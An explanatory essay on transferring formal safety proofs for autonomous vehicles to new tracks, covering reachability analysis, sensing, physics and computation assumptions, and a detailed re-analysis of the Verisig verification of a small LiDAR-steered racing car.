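# Extending a vehicle safety proof from one track to similar tracks, and the assumptions about sensing, vehicle physics and computation it needs

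## What a safety proof claims and what it means for it to transfer

A safety proof for a self-driving vehicle is a mathematical argument that the vehicle, as modeled by a set of equations, never reaches a dangerous state. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses "safety" to mean that a program should not reach a bad state, where what counts as bad depends on the task. For a car in a corridor, the bad states are those in which the car touches a wall or comes too near one. A proof is attractive because it covers every run from a whole range of starting positions, infinitely many runs in all, while testing covers only the runs actually driven.

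The equations describe one vehicle with one control program on one track. Most people who build vehicles also want to know whether the result still holds when the corridor is ten centimetres wider, the turns come in a different order, or the floor is wet. Transfer is the step from a proof about one track, model or environment to a justified safety claim about another.

### The closed loop and the sets in a proof

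A small car is driving along a corridor towards a right-angle turn. Its LiDAR sensor measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of many laser rays. A program turns those distances into a steering command, the car moves, and the LiDAR measures new distances from the new position. This cycle is called the closed loop. A safety proof has to cover the whole loop, not just the program, because whether a steering command is safe depends on where the car is and where the command will take it. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Case Study* before verifying the whole loop of a small racing car steered by a neural network.

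In symbols, the loop is

dx/dt = f(x, u), with u = controller(h(x, p)).

The state x lists the numbers that describe the car at one moment, such as its position, heading and speed. The command u is the steering angle. The function f describes the car's physics by giving the rate at which the state changes under a given command. The controller is the program, often a neural network, that computes the command. The observation model h gives the sensor readings in state x on track p. Here p lists the track's dimensions, such as corridor width, turn angle and the order of the segments.

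A proof starts from a set of states, because nobody can place a car on exactly the same spot twice. The reachable set at time t contains every state the modelled car can be in at that time after starting anywhere in the starting set. The unsafe set contains the states the car must avoid. The modelled car is safe up to a time limit if the reachable and unsafe sets have no state in common at any time before the limit. The safety margin is the smallest distance between the two sets over that time.

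Verification tools can compute reachable sets exactly only in special cases, so they usually compute a larger set that contains the true one. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true one, which completes the proof. An overlap is inconclusive, because the car might crash or the computed set might just be too large. Since the computed set contains the true one, the safety margin measured from it is a lower bound on the model's real margin.

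Such a proof fixes f, h, the controller, the starting set, the time limit and p. Strictly speaking, changing any of them creates a new theorem to prove. For example, a wider corridor changes p, a wet floor changes f, dust on the LiDAR changes h, and further training changes the controller.

The track parameters p affect both the unsafe set and the car's behaviour, so even a small change to a wall requires an argument that the car is still safe. Suppose the margin is 12 cm and one wall moves inwards by 5 cm. The new margin may not be 7 cm, because the LiDAR now measures different distances and the controller steers differently, which in turn changes the next reading and the next command. The reachable set therefore moves too, possibly towards the wall.

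### Four meanings of "the proof transfers"

People mean at least four different things when they say a safety proof transfers to another track, and evidence that would refute one of these claims may not count against another. Below, p₀ denotes the track in the original proof.

The simplest claim is that the modelled car is safe on every track in a stated set, such as all right-angle turns with corridors between 1.4 and 1.6 m wide. A crash in the model on any one of those tracks refutes the claim. To prove it, the verifier computes the reachable set while letting the parameters range over the whole set. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition in which the reachable set contains the outputs for every parameter value in a set Q and every disturbance within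 given bounds, and the system is safe if that set does not intersect the unsafe region at any time step. When the tracks vary, the walls vary too, and a position that is safe in a wide corridor may lie inside the wall of a narrow one. The verifier therefore has to compare each track's reachable states with that same track's walls.

A second claim is that safety holds on every track close enough to p₀. If the claim states how close, it is formally another claim about a stated set of tracks, but it is proved by bounding how fast the margin at p₀ can shrink as the track changes, rather than by computing new reachable sets. Only an unsafe track within the stated distance would refute it. Without a stated distance, the claim is almost impossible to refute and of little use, since the permitted change might be a tenth of a millimetre. The claim also needs a rule for measuring distance between tracks,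 which no proof supplies by itself. For example, the rule has to determine whether a turn that is five degrees sharper is closer to p₀ than a corridor that is five centimetres narrower.

A safety claim can also cover every track built from verified segments. The proof gives each segment a pre-region, the set of states in which the car must enter, and a post-region, the set of states in which it will leave. If each segment's post-region lies inside the pre-region of every segment that may follow it, a car that enters the first segment correctly will enter every later segment correctly, however long the track is. Refuting the claim requires a permitted sequence of segments on which the modelled car crashes. A joint where the regions do not fit removes the argument for safety but does not show that the car would crash. The claim can cover a track of a thousand turns that looks nothing like p₀,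 yet exclude a single turn whose corridor is one centimetre wider than the one in the library.

The remaining claim concerns most tracks drawn from a distribution. Somebody specifies how tracks arise at random, tests or verifies a sample, and concludes that a new track from the same source is safe with probability at least 1 − α. Conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound for new cases, is one way to get there. Because the sample itself might be a lucky one, a careful statement contains two probabilities:

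Pr over samples [ Pr over new tracks [safe] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is about tracks, and the outer one is about which tracks happened to be sampled. A single crash does not refute a claim that at least 95% of tracks are safe. If exactly 95% are safe, we should expect about five crashes on a hundred fresh tracks from the same source. Fifteen would happen by chance less than once in a thousand such trials, and would be strong evidence against the claim. Crashes on tracks from another source do not refute it, though they may show that it was the wrong claim to rely on. Even if the claim is true, it does not guarantee safety in the particular corridor ahead of the car, which may be one of the unsafe 5%.

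All of this also applies when p describes something other than walls. If p includes tyre grip, for example, the claim "it also works on wet roads" has the same four readings.

### From the model to the real corridor

All four claims compare one modelled track with another. Applying them to a real corridor also requires a link between the corridor and its model. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) uses a precise condition for this link, called reachset conformance, which requires that at every time step in every test case, the set of outputs the real system can produce lies inside the set the model can produce.

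This condition is sufficient because if the real set lies inside the model's set, and the model's set does not overlap the unsafe set, then the real set does not overlap it either. Lützow and Althoff, citing earlier work, call the condition necessary as well. If the real car can reach a position that the model rules out, and that position is defined as the unsafe one, then the model is safe but the car is not. So a model that leaves out even one possible behaviour cannot transfer every safety property, though it may still transfer the one that is needed.

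Conformance is hard to check because nobody can compute the reachable set of a physical car. Engineers can only drive the car and record what happens, so, as Lützow and Althoff acknowledge, they can check conformance on a finite number of samples but cannot prove it in general. Engineers usually enlarge the model's uncertainty until its predictions contain all the measurements, then attach a statistical guarantee for new ones. Lützow and colleagues show that conformance still holds when parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, so a team can measure components separately and still obtain a guarantee for the whole. Their experiments use a brake-system test bench, not a self-driving car. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds the difference between simulator and real system by a quantity that varies with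 the state and the command, and the bound holds with a stated probability.

Getting from a proof about corridor A to a claim about the real corridor B takes both kinds of transfer: a step from A to B within the model, and a step from the model of B to B itself. Measurements in A do not automatically support the second step. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), for example, the probability is taken over test cases as well as over the measurements in them, so the statistics do not cover a corridor unlike the test cases. A corridor can be unlike them even if its floor plan is the same. With one of the controllers that Ivanov and colleagues verified, the real car avoided the walls in nine runs out of ten when they had covered the corridor's reflective surfaces and in none out of ten when they had not, although every dimension in p was the same.

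A failed model-to-world claim is also detected differently, because one measurement outside the predicted set refutes conformance even if the car never goes near a wall. Engineers can therefore discover the failure before a crash.

### Assumptions as the link between two guarantees

Researchers who surveyed a decade of work on cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls physical equipment) arrange these pieces in a simple scheme:

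abstract guarantee + satisfied assumption ⇒ operational guarantee.

The abstract guarantee is the property proved about the model. The operational guarantee is the matching claim about the real vehicle in its real surroundings. An assumption is a condition that must hold for the abstract guarantee to yield the operational one, and it should be testable. For example, "each LiDAR distance is within 5 cm of the true distance" and "out of any ten consecutive readings, at most two go missing" are testable, while "the perception system works" hardly is.

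The proof shows only that the vehicle is safe if the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the vehicle may still be safe, by luck or because the safety margin was large enough. If the proof is correct and the vehicle crashes, at least one assumption was false, but the crash alone is not enough to identify which.

Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni (2026), in *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design*, describe a small drone that was supposed to follow walls at a distance of at least 200 mm but kept hitting them. They found no fault in the software and traced the problem to the localisation system. At one point it reported a distance of 210 mm when the true distance was 190 mm, so the controller carried on as designed. The property "the estimated distance stays above 200 mm" held even though the drone was closer to the wall than that. They propose including the localisation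 error in the model and keeping a larger estimated distance. If the error never exceeds 20 mm, an estimate of at least 220 mm is enough. This replaces a tacit assumption of good localisation with an error bound that can be checked, although a 30 mm error would still invalidate the guarantee. The mechanism is general, but the example is a single incident and gives no failure rate.

For a vehicle, most assumptions fall into three groups, and each group corresponds to a part of the loop equation:

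- Sensing and perception assumptions concern h: what the sensors measure, and what software infers from the measurements. A laser ray that bounces off a shiny surface can make a wall look like open space.
- Assumptions about vehicle physics concern f. The tyres do not slide sideways, the brakes deliver the expected deceleration, the wheels reach the angle that the controller asked for.
- Computation assumptions concern the equals sign in u = controller(h(x, p)). As written, the command follows from the state instantly and exactly. A real computer reads its sensors at intervals, takes time to calculate and rounds its numbers. At 2 m/s and ten commands per second, the car travels 20 cm between one command and the next.

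Di Placido and colleagues divide assumptions in nearly the same way, into perception, computation and actuation. Two conditions fall outside these groups. The actual car must start inside the starting set, and the actual corridor must have the dimensions in p. These conditions are often the easiest to check, but they may still go unchecked.

### Which assumptions researchers state

The survey behind the scheme covered 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (methods that supervise a system while it operates). The researchers extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and classified them by grounded-theory coding, which develops categories through repeated reading of the texts instead of fixing them in advance. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags for its content, and used 21 more tags to record the kind of language a formal version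 would need, such as arithmetic, logic or probability. Nine tags described the guarantees. The researchers then sorted the 14 content tags into four broad categories, with two people coding a sample of 10 to 20% and settling their disagreements. The percentages are calculated from 637 labels instead of 423 assumptions, presumably because an assumption could carry several tags.

| Category | What it includes | Share of 637 labels |
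|---|---|---|
| Modelling | choice of mathematical abstraction, fidelity of the model, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | surroundings and other agents, human behaviour, faults, tools taken as given | 19.0% |
| Physical | dynamics, actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Almost half of the 637 labels fall under two tags, the choice of abstraction (35.5%) and the validity of the model (14.3%). Assumptions about starting states account for 6.0%. Timing, sensing and perception each account for less than 6%, and sensing and perception together account for about 54 labels.

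Safety is the most common guarantee in these papers, at 27% of 496 guarantee labels. Perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind claims about performance or about whether a valid plan exists. Explicit assumptions about neural networks are rare throughout. Most papers treat the network like any other mathematical function, and the few that state a condition typically mention something like a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the output can change per unit change in the input. Many safety and robustness results also hold only from a declared set of starting states, which a reader who sees the word "safe" in an abstract may well miss.

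Statements of uncertainty can be similarly ambiguous. Probability, distributions and statistics account for 14.1% of 2,299 labels for language features, and papers often express uncertainty through fixed bounds instead. A bound such as "the error is at most 5 cm" may be a physical limit or only the largest error observed in an afternoon of testing. The formula is the same in both cases, but it gives very different support to an operational guarantee.

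These figures are uncertain because the coding was manual and the broad abstraction tag can include assumptions that belong under sensing, perception or neural networks. The researchers note that papers sometimes include timing and perception within a larger model. So 8.5% probably understates how many proofs depend on sensing. It is better evidence of how seldom authors state that dependence separately, and an assumption that is not stated separately is hard for anyone else to test. The search also used fixed keywords and required explicit guarantees, which favours modelling and verification over reports from deployed systems, and it did not target research on timing or security. Page limits may explain some omissions. The engineers behind a deployed vehicle may have a thorough list of sensor conditions that never appeared in a paper, which this count cannot detect.

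## A small racing car verified on one right-angle turn

The small racing car is a good first case because Ivanov and colleagues proved a result about a model of it and then drove the real car. The car's network takes raw LiDAR distances as input, whereas earlier closed-loop proofs dealt with networks that took a few numbers, such as position and speed, or with tightly constrained surroundings. Ivanov and colleagues released the study as a preprint in October 2019 and presented it at a conference on hybrid systems in 2020, and the results differ slightly between the two versions.

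The car belongs to the RoboRacer research platform, formerly called F1/10 and then F1TENTH. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) describes it as a vehicle, typically one-tenth scale, with a 2D LiDAR, cameras and an onboard computer, that many groups use for research and teaching.

### The car and the corridor as equations

Four numbers describe the modelled car: its coordinates x and y on the floor, its speed v and its heading θ. They change as follows, where u is now the throttle and δ the steering angle:

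dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dv/dt = −c_a v + c_a c_m (u − c_h)

dθ/dt = v tan(δ) / (l_f + l_r)

This is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the front wheels into one and the rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slides sideways. Ivanov and colleagues fitted its constants to their car, with an acceleration constant c_a = 1.633, a motor constant c_m = 0.2 and a hysteresis constant c_h = 4. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and the rear are l_f = l_r = 0.225 m.

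The throttle stays at 16, so the network controls only the steering, up to 15 degrees either way. The car's speed settles at 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 m/s, where its modelled acceleration is zero. With the steering at its limit, the modelled car turns on a radius of 0.45 / tan 15°, or about 1.7 m, and at top speed it takes about 1.1 seconds to turn through a right angle. The controller issues ten commands a second, so it issues roughly eleven during the turn.

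The full bicycle model also has a slip angle, the angle between where the car points and where its centre of mass is going. Ivanov and colleagues set it to zero because most verification tools for such systems cannot handle the inverse tangent in its formula. They argue that the angle is small at low speed, and they saw no significant loss in the model's predictions. The formula gives an angle of about 7.6 degrees at full steering, which is not tiny. But a zero slip angle is exactly right for the point midway between the rear wheels, so the simplification mostly changes which point on the car the model follows. Ivanov and colleagues consider the kinematic model reasonable below about 5 m/s, and their car drove well below that speed.

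The LiDAR sends out 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, from 135 degrees on one side of the car's heading to 135 degrees on the other. The model caps readings at 5 m, since the real unit was unreliable beyond that. A ray that meets a wall head-on travels the perpendicular distance d. If it arrives at an angle φ from the perpendicular, it travels d / cos φ. Near the turn a ray can meet any of four walls, so the observation model has four cases. On a floor plan where the car drives upwards and then turns right, they are:

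| Direction of ray i, θ + α_i | Wall | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| up to θ_r | right | d_r / cos(90° + θ + α_i) |
| from θ_r to −90° | bottom | d_b / cos(180° + θ + α_i) |
| from −90° to θ_l | top | d_t / cos(θ + α_i) |
| above θ_l | left | d_l / cos(90° − θ − α_i) |

Here α_i is the ray's angle relative to the car's heading, the four values of d are the distances to the walls, and θ_l and θ_r are the directions of the turn's two corners.

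The cosine makes some ray lengths extremely sensitive to heading. If a wall is 0.75 m away, a ray 20 degrees from the perpendicular is 80 cm long, and one more degree of heading changes that by about half a centimetre. A ray at 80 degrees is 4.3 m long, and one more degree adds almost half a metre. A small uncertainty in the car's heading therefore causes a large uncertainty in the network's input.

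### The networks and the property

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn more reward. The car earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for crashing. On the straights it also lost points for hard steering, partly because smoother networks are easier to verify. They used two training algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3, and two network sizes, with two hidden layers of either 64 or 128 neurons. For each of the four combinations they trained three controllers that read 21 rays, twelve in all, and they trained four more controllers that read 41 or 61 rays.

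The proof must show that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during the next 7 seconds. That gives the car enough time to reach top speed, take the turn and get roughly halfway down the next hallway. The model treats the car as a point, so the 0.3 m also has to leave room for the car's body. The track is nominally a square with four identical turns, but the proof covers only the first. Extending it to the other three requires an argument about how segments join, which a later five-segment proof supplies.

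### How Verisig handles a neural network

Tools for computing the reachable sets of machines existed before neural network verification. Many of them work on hybrid systems, which are models that switch from one set of differential equations to another. For example, the temperature of a room with a thermostat follows one equation while the heating is on and another while it is off. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) rewrites a neural network as a hybrid system, so that an existing tool can analyse the network and the car together.

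The method relies on a property of the function inside each neuron. The racing car's networks use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, whose derivative is 1 − tanh². Suppose the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs is z, and define g(t) = tanh(tz). Then

g(0) = 0, dg/dt = z(1 − g²), g(1) = tanh(z).

A tool that can follow differential equations can therefore start g at 0 and run the equation until t = 1 to get exactly the neuron's output. The car stays still in the model while the tool works through the network, because t is separate from time on the track.

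Each layer becomes one mode of the hybrid system. All the neurons in the layer run in parallel from t = 0 to t = 1, and then the system jumps to the next mode, computes new weighted sums from the outputs, and resets t and g to zero. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes L + 1 modes with 2N continuous variables, plus a couple for bookkeeping. This step involves no approximation, because the hybrid system's reachable outputs are exactly the network's. However, the neurons must use a smooth function such as tanh or the sigmoid, which rules out the popular ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise.

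A second tool, Flow*, introduces approximation when it computes the reachable set. It encloses the states in Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In 7 seconds the car goes through 70 rounds of LiDAR readings, network output and motion. The error intervals can grow in every round, until the enclosure touches a wall that the modelled car would never reach.

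### Slices, paths and the limit of about 40 rays

To reduce the starting uncertainty, Ivanov and colleagues cut the 20 cm start range into 0.5 cm slices and verified each separately. If all 40 slices are safe, so is the whole range. If a proof failed, they tried 0.2 cm slices (100 in total), and then 0.1 cm slices. They gave up on a controller if verification with 0.1 cm slices had not finished after ten hours.

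Verifying a controller takes a lot of computing. For one of the easier controllers, each slice took 4,731 seconds on average, and all 40 took about 53 hours. One of the larger DDPG networks needed 100 slices at 16,758 seconds each, or more than 460 hours. Flow* runs on a single core, but the team's 80-core machine could work on many slices at once.

Thin slices also reduce how often the tool must split its analysis between the four cases in the LiDAR model. If the set of possible positions is wide enough, a ray might pass a corner or hit the wall before it. The tool must then follow both possibilities to the end, each with its own readings, steering and motion. Five such rays can produce up to 32 combinations, and the next step can split each of them again, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of rays. The 21-ray proofs that succeeded had little splitting, with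 the average number of paths between 1.3 and 3.0.

With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 slices for a 64-neuron network, and the team stopped the other two after 24 hours. That left the controller's safety unproven for 4 mm of the start range. Verisig did not finish verifying the 128-neuron network with 41 rays, or either size of network with 61. "About 40 rays" is therefore a rough limit, based on four networks, one for each combination of size and ray count, and it is far below 1,081.

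Most of the verification time went on the car and the LiDAR rather than the neural network. Ivanov and colleagues put the network's share at roughly 10%. That matches the published timings for the 64-neuron controllers, but the share is 17 to 20% for the 128-neuron ones. Even a much faster method for the network alone would therefore have saved at most a fifth of the time.

### In the hallway

The team then tested the twelve 21-ray controllers in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. The real hallway also had reflective surfaces, which the model lacked. These can keep a ray from returning to the sensor, so that a wall looks like open space. The resulting error can be metres, much larger than ordinary measurement noise. With the car standing still, more than 90% of the rays that did return were within 5 cm of the model's prediction.

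Each of the twelve controllers drove ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway as it was. In the published paper, the car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with the surfaces covered and 72 of 120 with them exposed. The preprint also reports 109 for the covered hallway, but 76 for the exposed one. The difference comes entirely from one TD3 controller with 128 neurons per layer, which avoided the walls in 9 of 10 exposed runs in the preprint and 5 of 10 in the published paper. The number of controllers with a proof also changed, from seven in the preprint to ten in the published paper. Ivanov and colleagues do not explain either change.

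Adding up the individual scores by verification status gives:

| Runs without hitting a wall | Preprint, 2019 | Published, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces covered, verified controllers | 64 of 70 | 90 of 100 |
| Surfaces covered, other controllers | 45 of 50 | 19 of 20 |
| Surfaces exposed, verified controllers | 47 of 70 | 64 of 100 |
| Surfaces exposed, other controllers | 29 of 50 | 8 of 20 |

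### Did verification predict safe driving?

With the surfaces covered, verified controllers avoided the walls in 90% of runs and the others in 95%. These scores are hard to reconcile with the conclusion Ivanov and colleagues draw from the same runs, that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance". The correlation coefficient between having a proof and completing a run safely is −0.06, or 0.02 using the preprint's figures, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Ivanov and colleagues also note that the crashes were spread evenly across the networks. If that is so, verification status cannot have predicted them.

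They may have meant only that networks with a proof mostly drive safely where the hallway resembles the model, which is true. But the proof rules out every crash, so ten crashes in 100 runs by verified controllers mean that some assumption failed even with the hallway's surfaces covered. The team traced these crashes to remaining LiDAR faults. The test was also easier to pass than the theorem. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, while the proof guarantees a distance of at least 0.3 m. A run that passed 10 cm from the wall would have contradicted the model but still counted as safe.

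A deeper problem with comparing verified and unverified controllers is that a missing proof is little evidence that a controller is unsafe. Verisig did not find any of the unverified controllers unsafe. In the preprint, four of the five proofs without a result ran out of time, and the software crashed during the fifth. The published version has proofs for three of those five controllers. All twelve controllers might be safe in the model, in which case the comparison has no unsafe group.

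With the surfaces exposed, the published figures show verified controllers completing 64% of runs safely and unverified ones 40%, but this gap seems to come from the training algorithm. All six TD3 controllers had proofs by then, and they completed 50 of 60 exposed runs safely, while the six DDPG controllers completed 22 of 60. Among the DDPG controllers, the four with proofs completed 14 of 40 and the two without completed 8 of 20, so the advantage disappears. Two verified controllers completed only 0 and 2 of their ten runs, while an unverified one completed 8. The ten runs of one controller are far from independent, so the comparison rests on twelve networks, and only two of them are unverified, which is too few to establish much in either direction.

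Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network which needs thinner slices is less robust to changes in its inputs. This is plausible, because a network whose output changes abruptly is both harder to enclose and more easily thrown off by a bad reading. In the exposed hallway, networks that Verisig could handle in 0.5 cm slices completed 52 of 70 runs, while those that needed 0.2 cm slices completed 12 of 30. But six of the seven networks in the 0.5 cm group were trained with TD3, and the only DDPG network among them completed only 2 of its 10 runs, so the data cannot separate the effect of slice size from that of the training algorithm.

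Simulation predicted the results in the exposed hallway fairly well once the team removed five rays at random around the turn, imitating a scan that had preceded a real crash. They tested four of the controllers this way.

| Controller | Safe in simulation with five missing rays | Safe in the exposed hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
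| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulated percentages do not match the hallway results closely, but the simulation does rank the weak controllers below the strong ones. All four have proofs in the published version, so no one could have told them apart from the proofs alone. The team chose these four to illustrate a contrast and designed the fault after seeing the crashes, so the simulation explains the crashes more than it predicts them. It still locates the problem, which is that the theorem was about an h in which every ray comes back, and some rays did not come back in the exposed hallway.

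One could add missing rays to the model and prove the property again, but that requires a controller that can handle them. Ivanov and colleagues could not train one, even with added measurement noise and varied starting positions. Others have since tested safety monitors using a controller from this study with three or five rays missing, as in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025).

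### What later tools manage

The 2020 verification limits apply to the first version of Verisig. *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, presents a replacement that uses Taylor models for the network as well, keeps the models' error intervals smaller, and spreads the work over several processors. Tools of this kind are now compared in an annual friendly competition. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) documents the 2025 round, in which five tools attempted 12 benchmarks, and the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), covers the latest round.

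*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) models the same type of car at high speed with seven variables and trains a neural network to estimate the states from which the car can still avoid leaving the track. The result can be used as a filter that corrects unsafe commands, whereas Verisig checks an existing controller. The car needed more computation and data than a 13-variable quadrotor model, so the number of variables is a poor guide to the difficulty of such a problem.

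The closest successor to the hallway study is *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025). It uses the same bicycle equations, constants and number of rays (21), but its proof no longer models the rays. A neural network and a filter estimate how far the car is from a reference path and how far its heading is off. A simple rule then steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the combined error. Geng and colleagues measured the estimation errors in simulated runs and derived separate bounds for different regions of the corridor, since most of the error occurs near the corner. Verisig then has to consider all the estimates within those bounds, but no others.

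The best of the newer results guarantee a clearance of about 21 cm from the walls over 50 steps, or 5 seconds, from a starting box of 0.2 by 1 m. The computation took between about 150 and 235 hours, depending on how the corridor was divided. The older proof guaranteed 30 cm over 7 seconds, but neither result is simply stronger, because the older one covered a 20 cm starting range instead of a box and a different controller.

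The steering rule also made the number of paths multiply, because the proof must cover both a left and a right command whenever the estimated error could have either sign. Geng and colleagues merge similar paths into one larger set and cap how many the tool may keep. With at most 25 paths per step, one proof took 49 hours and guaranteed that the car stays at least 9 cm from the wall. With 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 cm. Raising the cap further added hours without increasing the guaranteed distance, because the car is closest to the wall before there are more than 100 paths.

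With this method, a LiDAR with more rays doesn't necessarily make the reachability computation larger, and the proof doesn't need the laser equations. But the guarantee holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty, and only for runs that resemble those used to set the error bounds. Geng and colleagues generated 4,000 runs in a simulator, using half to set the bounds and half to test them, and about 97% of the test runs stayed within bounds. Extending the guarantee to the reflective hallway would require collecting runs there, with the car's true position known at every step, and the missing rays might well make the bounds too wide to prove safety.

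## The same turn with slightly different walls

Suppose one wall of a hallway stands 2 cm further in than the floor plan shows. The car, the network and the starting positions are the same as in the proof by Ivanov and colleagues, but the track parameters p have changed, so the theorem no longer applies. The car may still be safe, depending on how much the shifted wall changes its path and how much clearance the old proof left between the car and the walls.

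Some changes to the walls need no new argument. If both walls of the first hallway shift 2 cm to the left, the modelled track keeps its shape, and a car that has not moved is 2 cm further right within it. The proof covers a 20 cm range of starting positions across the hallway, so it covers this case if the car is still within that range. Moving only one wall changes the hallway's width, which a different starting position cannot reproduce.

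### From the wall to the steering command

Moving a wall by Δ changes the reading of a ray that arrives at an angle φ from the perpendicular by Δ / cos φ. A 2 cm movement therefore changes the reading by 2 cm head-on, 4 cm at 60 degrees and about 11.5 cm at 80 degrees. The model caps readings at 5 m, which limits the effect. When the wall is 0.75 m away, rays beyond about 81 degrees read 5 m both before and after the move, so no reading changes by much more than 13 cm. When the wall is 0.3 m away, the limit rises to about 33 cm.

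Measured distances change much more at the inside corner of the turn. For a car in the middle of a corridor 1.5 m wide, 1 m short of that corner, a ray that just touches the corner is 1.25 m long, while a ray aimed slightly further forward misses it and travels 3.1 m to the far wall of the next hallway. If the inside wall moves in by 2 cm, its corner blocks a further band of directions about 0.7 degrees wide. The distance measured along any ray in that band falls by 1.9 m, more than 90 times the movement of the wall.

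A full LiDAR scan, with a ray every quarter of a degree, always has two or three rays in that band. The verified networks read only 21 rays, spread over 230 degrees because of a hardware problem with the LiDAR, so usually none of them is affected. But as the car moves, the corner passes one ray after another. Moving the wall changes when each ray's reading jumps, so the network may receive the jump one command earlier or later than in the original proof.

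### Why the standard bound is nearly useless

The textbook way to limit the effect on the car's path starts from the Lipschitz constants of the loop's parts, meaning the most their outputs can change per unit of input. Let e(t) be the difference between the car's state on the new track and its state on the old one. Write F_x and F_u for the Lipschitz constants of the physics f with respect to the state and the command, K for the controller's constant, and H_x and H_p for those of the observation model with respect to the state and the track. The readings then differ by at most H_x e + H_p Δ, and the commands by at most K times that. Putting this into the physics gives

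de/dt ≤ F_x e + F_u K (H_x e + H_p Δ) = a e + b Δ,

where a = F_x + F_u K H_x and b = F_u K H_p. If both cars start in the same state, Grönwall's inequality turns this limit on the growth rate into a limit on the difference itself:

e(t) ≤ (b/a) (e^(at) − 1) Δ.

On the right, e is the number 2.718. Suppose a and b are both 1 per second. After 7 seconds the factor in front of Δ is about 1,100, so moving the wall by 2 cm could move the car by up to 22 m, in a corridor 1.5 m wide. A proof with a 12 cm margin would cover wall movements of only up to about 0.1 mm. At the inside corner there is no bound, because the reading jumps and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

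Even 1 per second is optimistic. Consider a simple steering rule for the same car that turns the wheels back by 1.8 degrees for every 10 cm the car is off the centre line, and by 0.75 degrees for every degree its heading is off. At 2.4 m/s and with a wheelbase of 0.45 m, small deviations y (sideways, in metres) and θ (heading, in radians) follow

dy/dt = 2.4 θ

dθ/dt = −1.67 y − 4 θ.

This loop brings a car that starts 10 cm off the line to within 1 cm of it in about two seconds. But Lipschitz constants measure only the size of an effect, not its sign, so the bound would be the same for a car that steers away from the line. Even with the most favourable weighting of metres against radians, the bound allows deviations to grow exponentially at a rate of 4.8 per second, or by a factor of more than 10^14 over 7 seconds.

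### Loops in which paths converge

A closed loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other at some minimum rate c, measured in a suitably weighted distance. To establish this, one has to examine the derivatives of the whole loop with their signs, in every state the car might visit. The inequality then becomes de/dt ≤ −c e + b Δ, and for two cars with the same start it gives

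e(t) ≤ (b/c) (1 − e^(−ct)) Δ ≤ b Δ / c.

The deviation now has an upper bound that does not depend on how long the car drives. If the steering rule above aims for the midpoint between the walls, moving one wall by 2 cm moves the midpoint by 1 cm. The car settles on the new line without overshooting, so its path never moves by more than 1 cm.

However, no car's loop contracts in every direction. If two cars drive along a straight hallway at the same speed, one behind the other, they stay the same distance apart, and steering cannot change that. In the racing car's model, differences in speed decay at a rate of 1.6 per second, but any difference in forward position persists into the turn, where it again changes the time at which each ray passes the corner. An argument from contraction therefore has to bound the forward difference separately and deal with the jumps.

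The verified networks differ in how close they come to contraction. In simulations by Ivanov and colleagues, two of the DDPG-trained networks drove along drastically different paths depending on where the car started. The preprint already contains a proof for one of these two, so a proof for one track does not mean that small differences die out.

### How much margin is enough

Suppose the old proof has a safety margin m, and the car's position on the new track never differs from its old position at the same moment by more than D. Every point of the new unsafe region lies within Δ of the old unsafe region. The distance between the car and the new unsafe region is then at least m − D − Δ, so the modelled car is safe on the new track if

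m > D + Δ.

With the contracting rule, D is 1 cm and Δ is 2 cm, so any margin above 3 cm is enough. The condition is cautious because it adds the car's movement to the wall's as if the car moved towards the wall that came closer, but the car actually moves away from it. If a wall moves outwards, no new points become unsafe and Δ drops out, but D remains, so widening the corridor can still cause a crash.

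Applying the condition to the racing car would require knowing how far the reachable set stays from the 0.3 m zone along the walls. Ivanov and colleagues show that the set stays outside this zone, but they do not report the distance.

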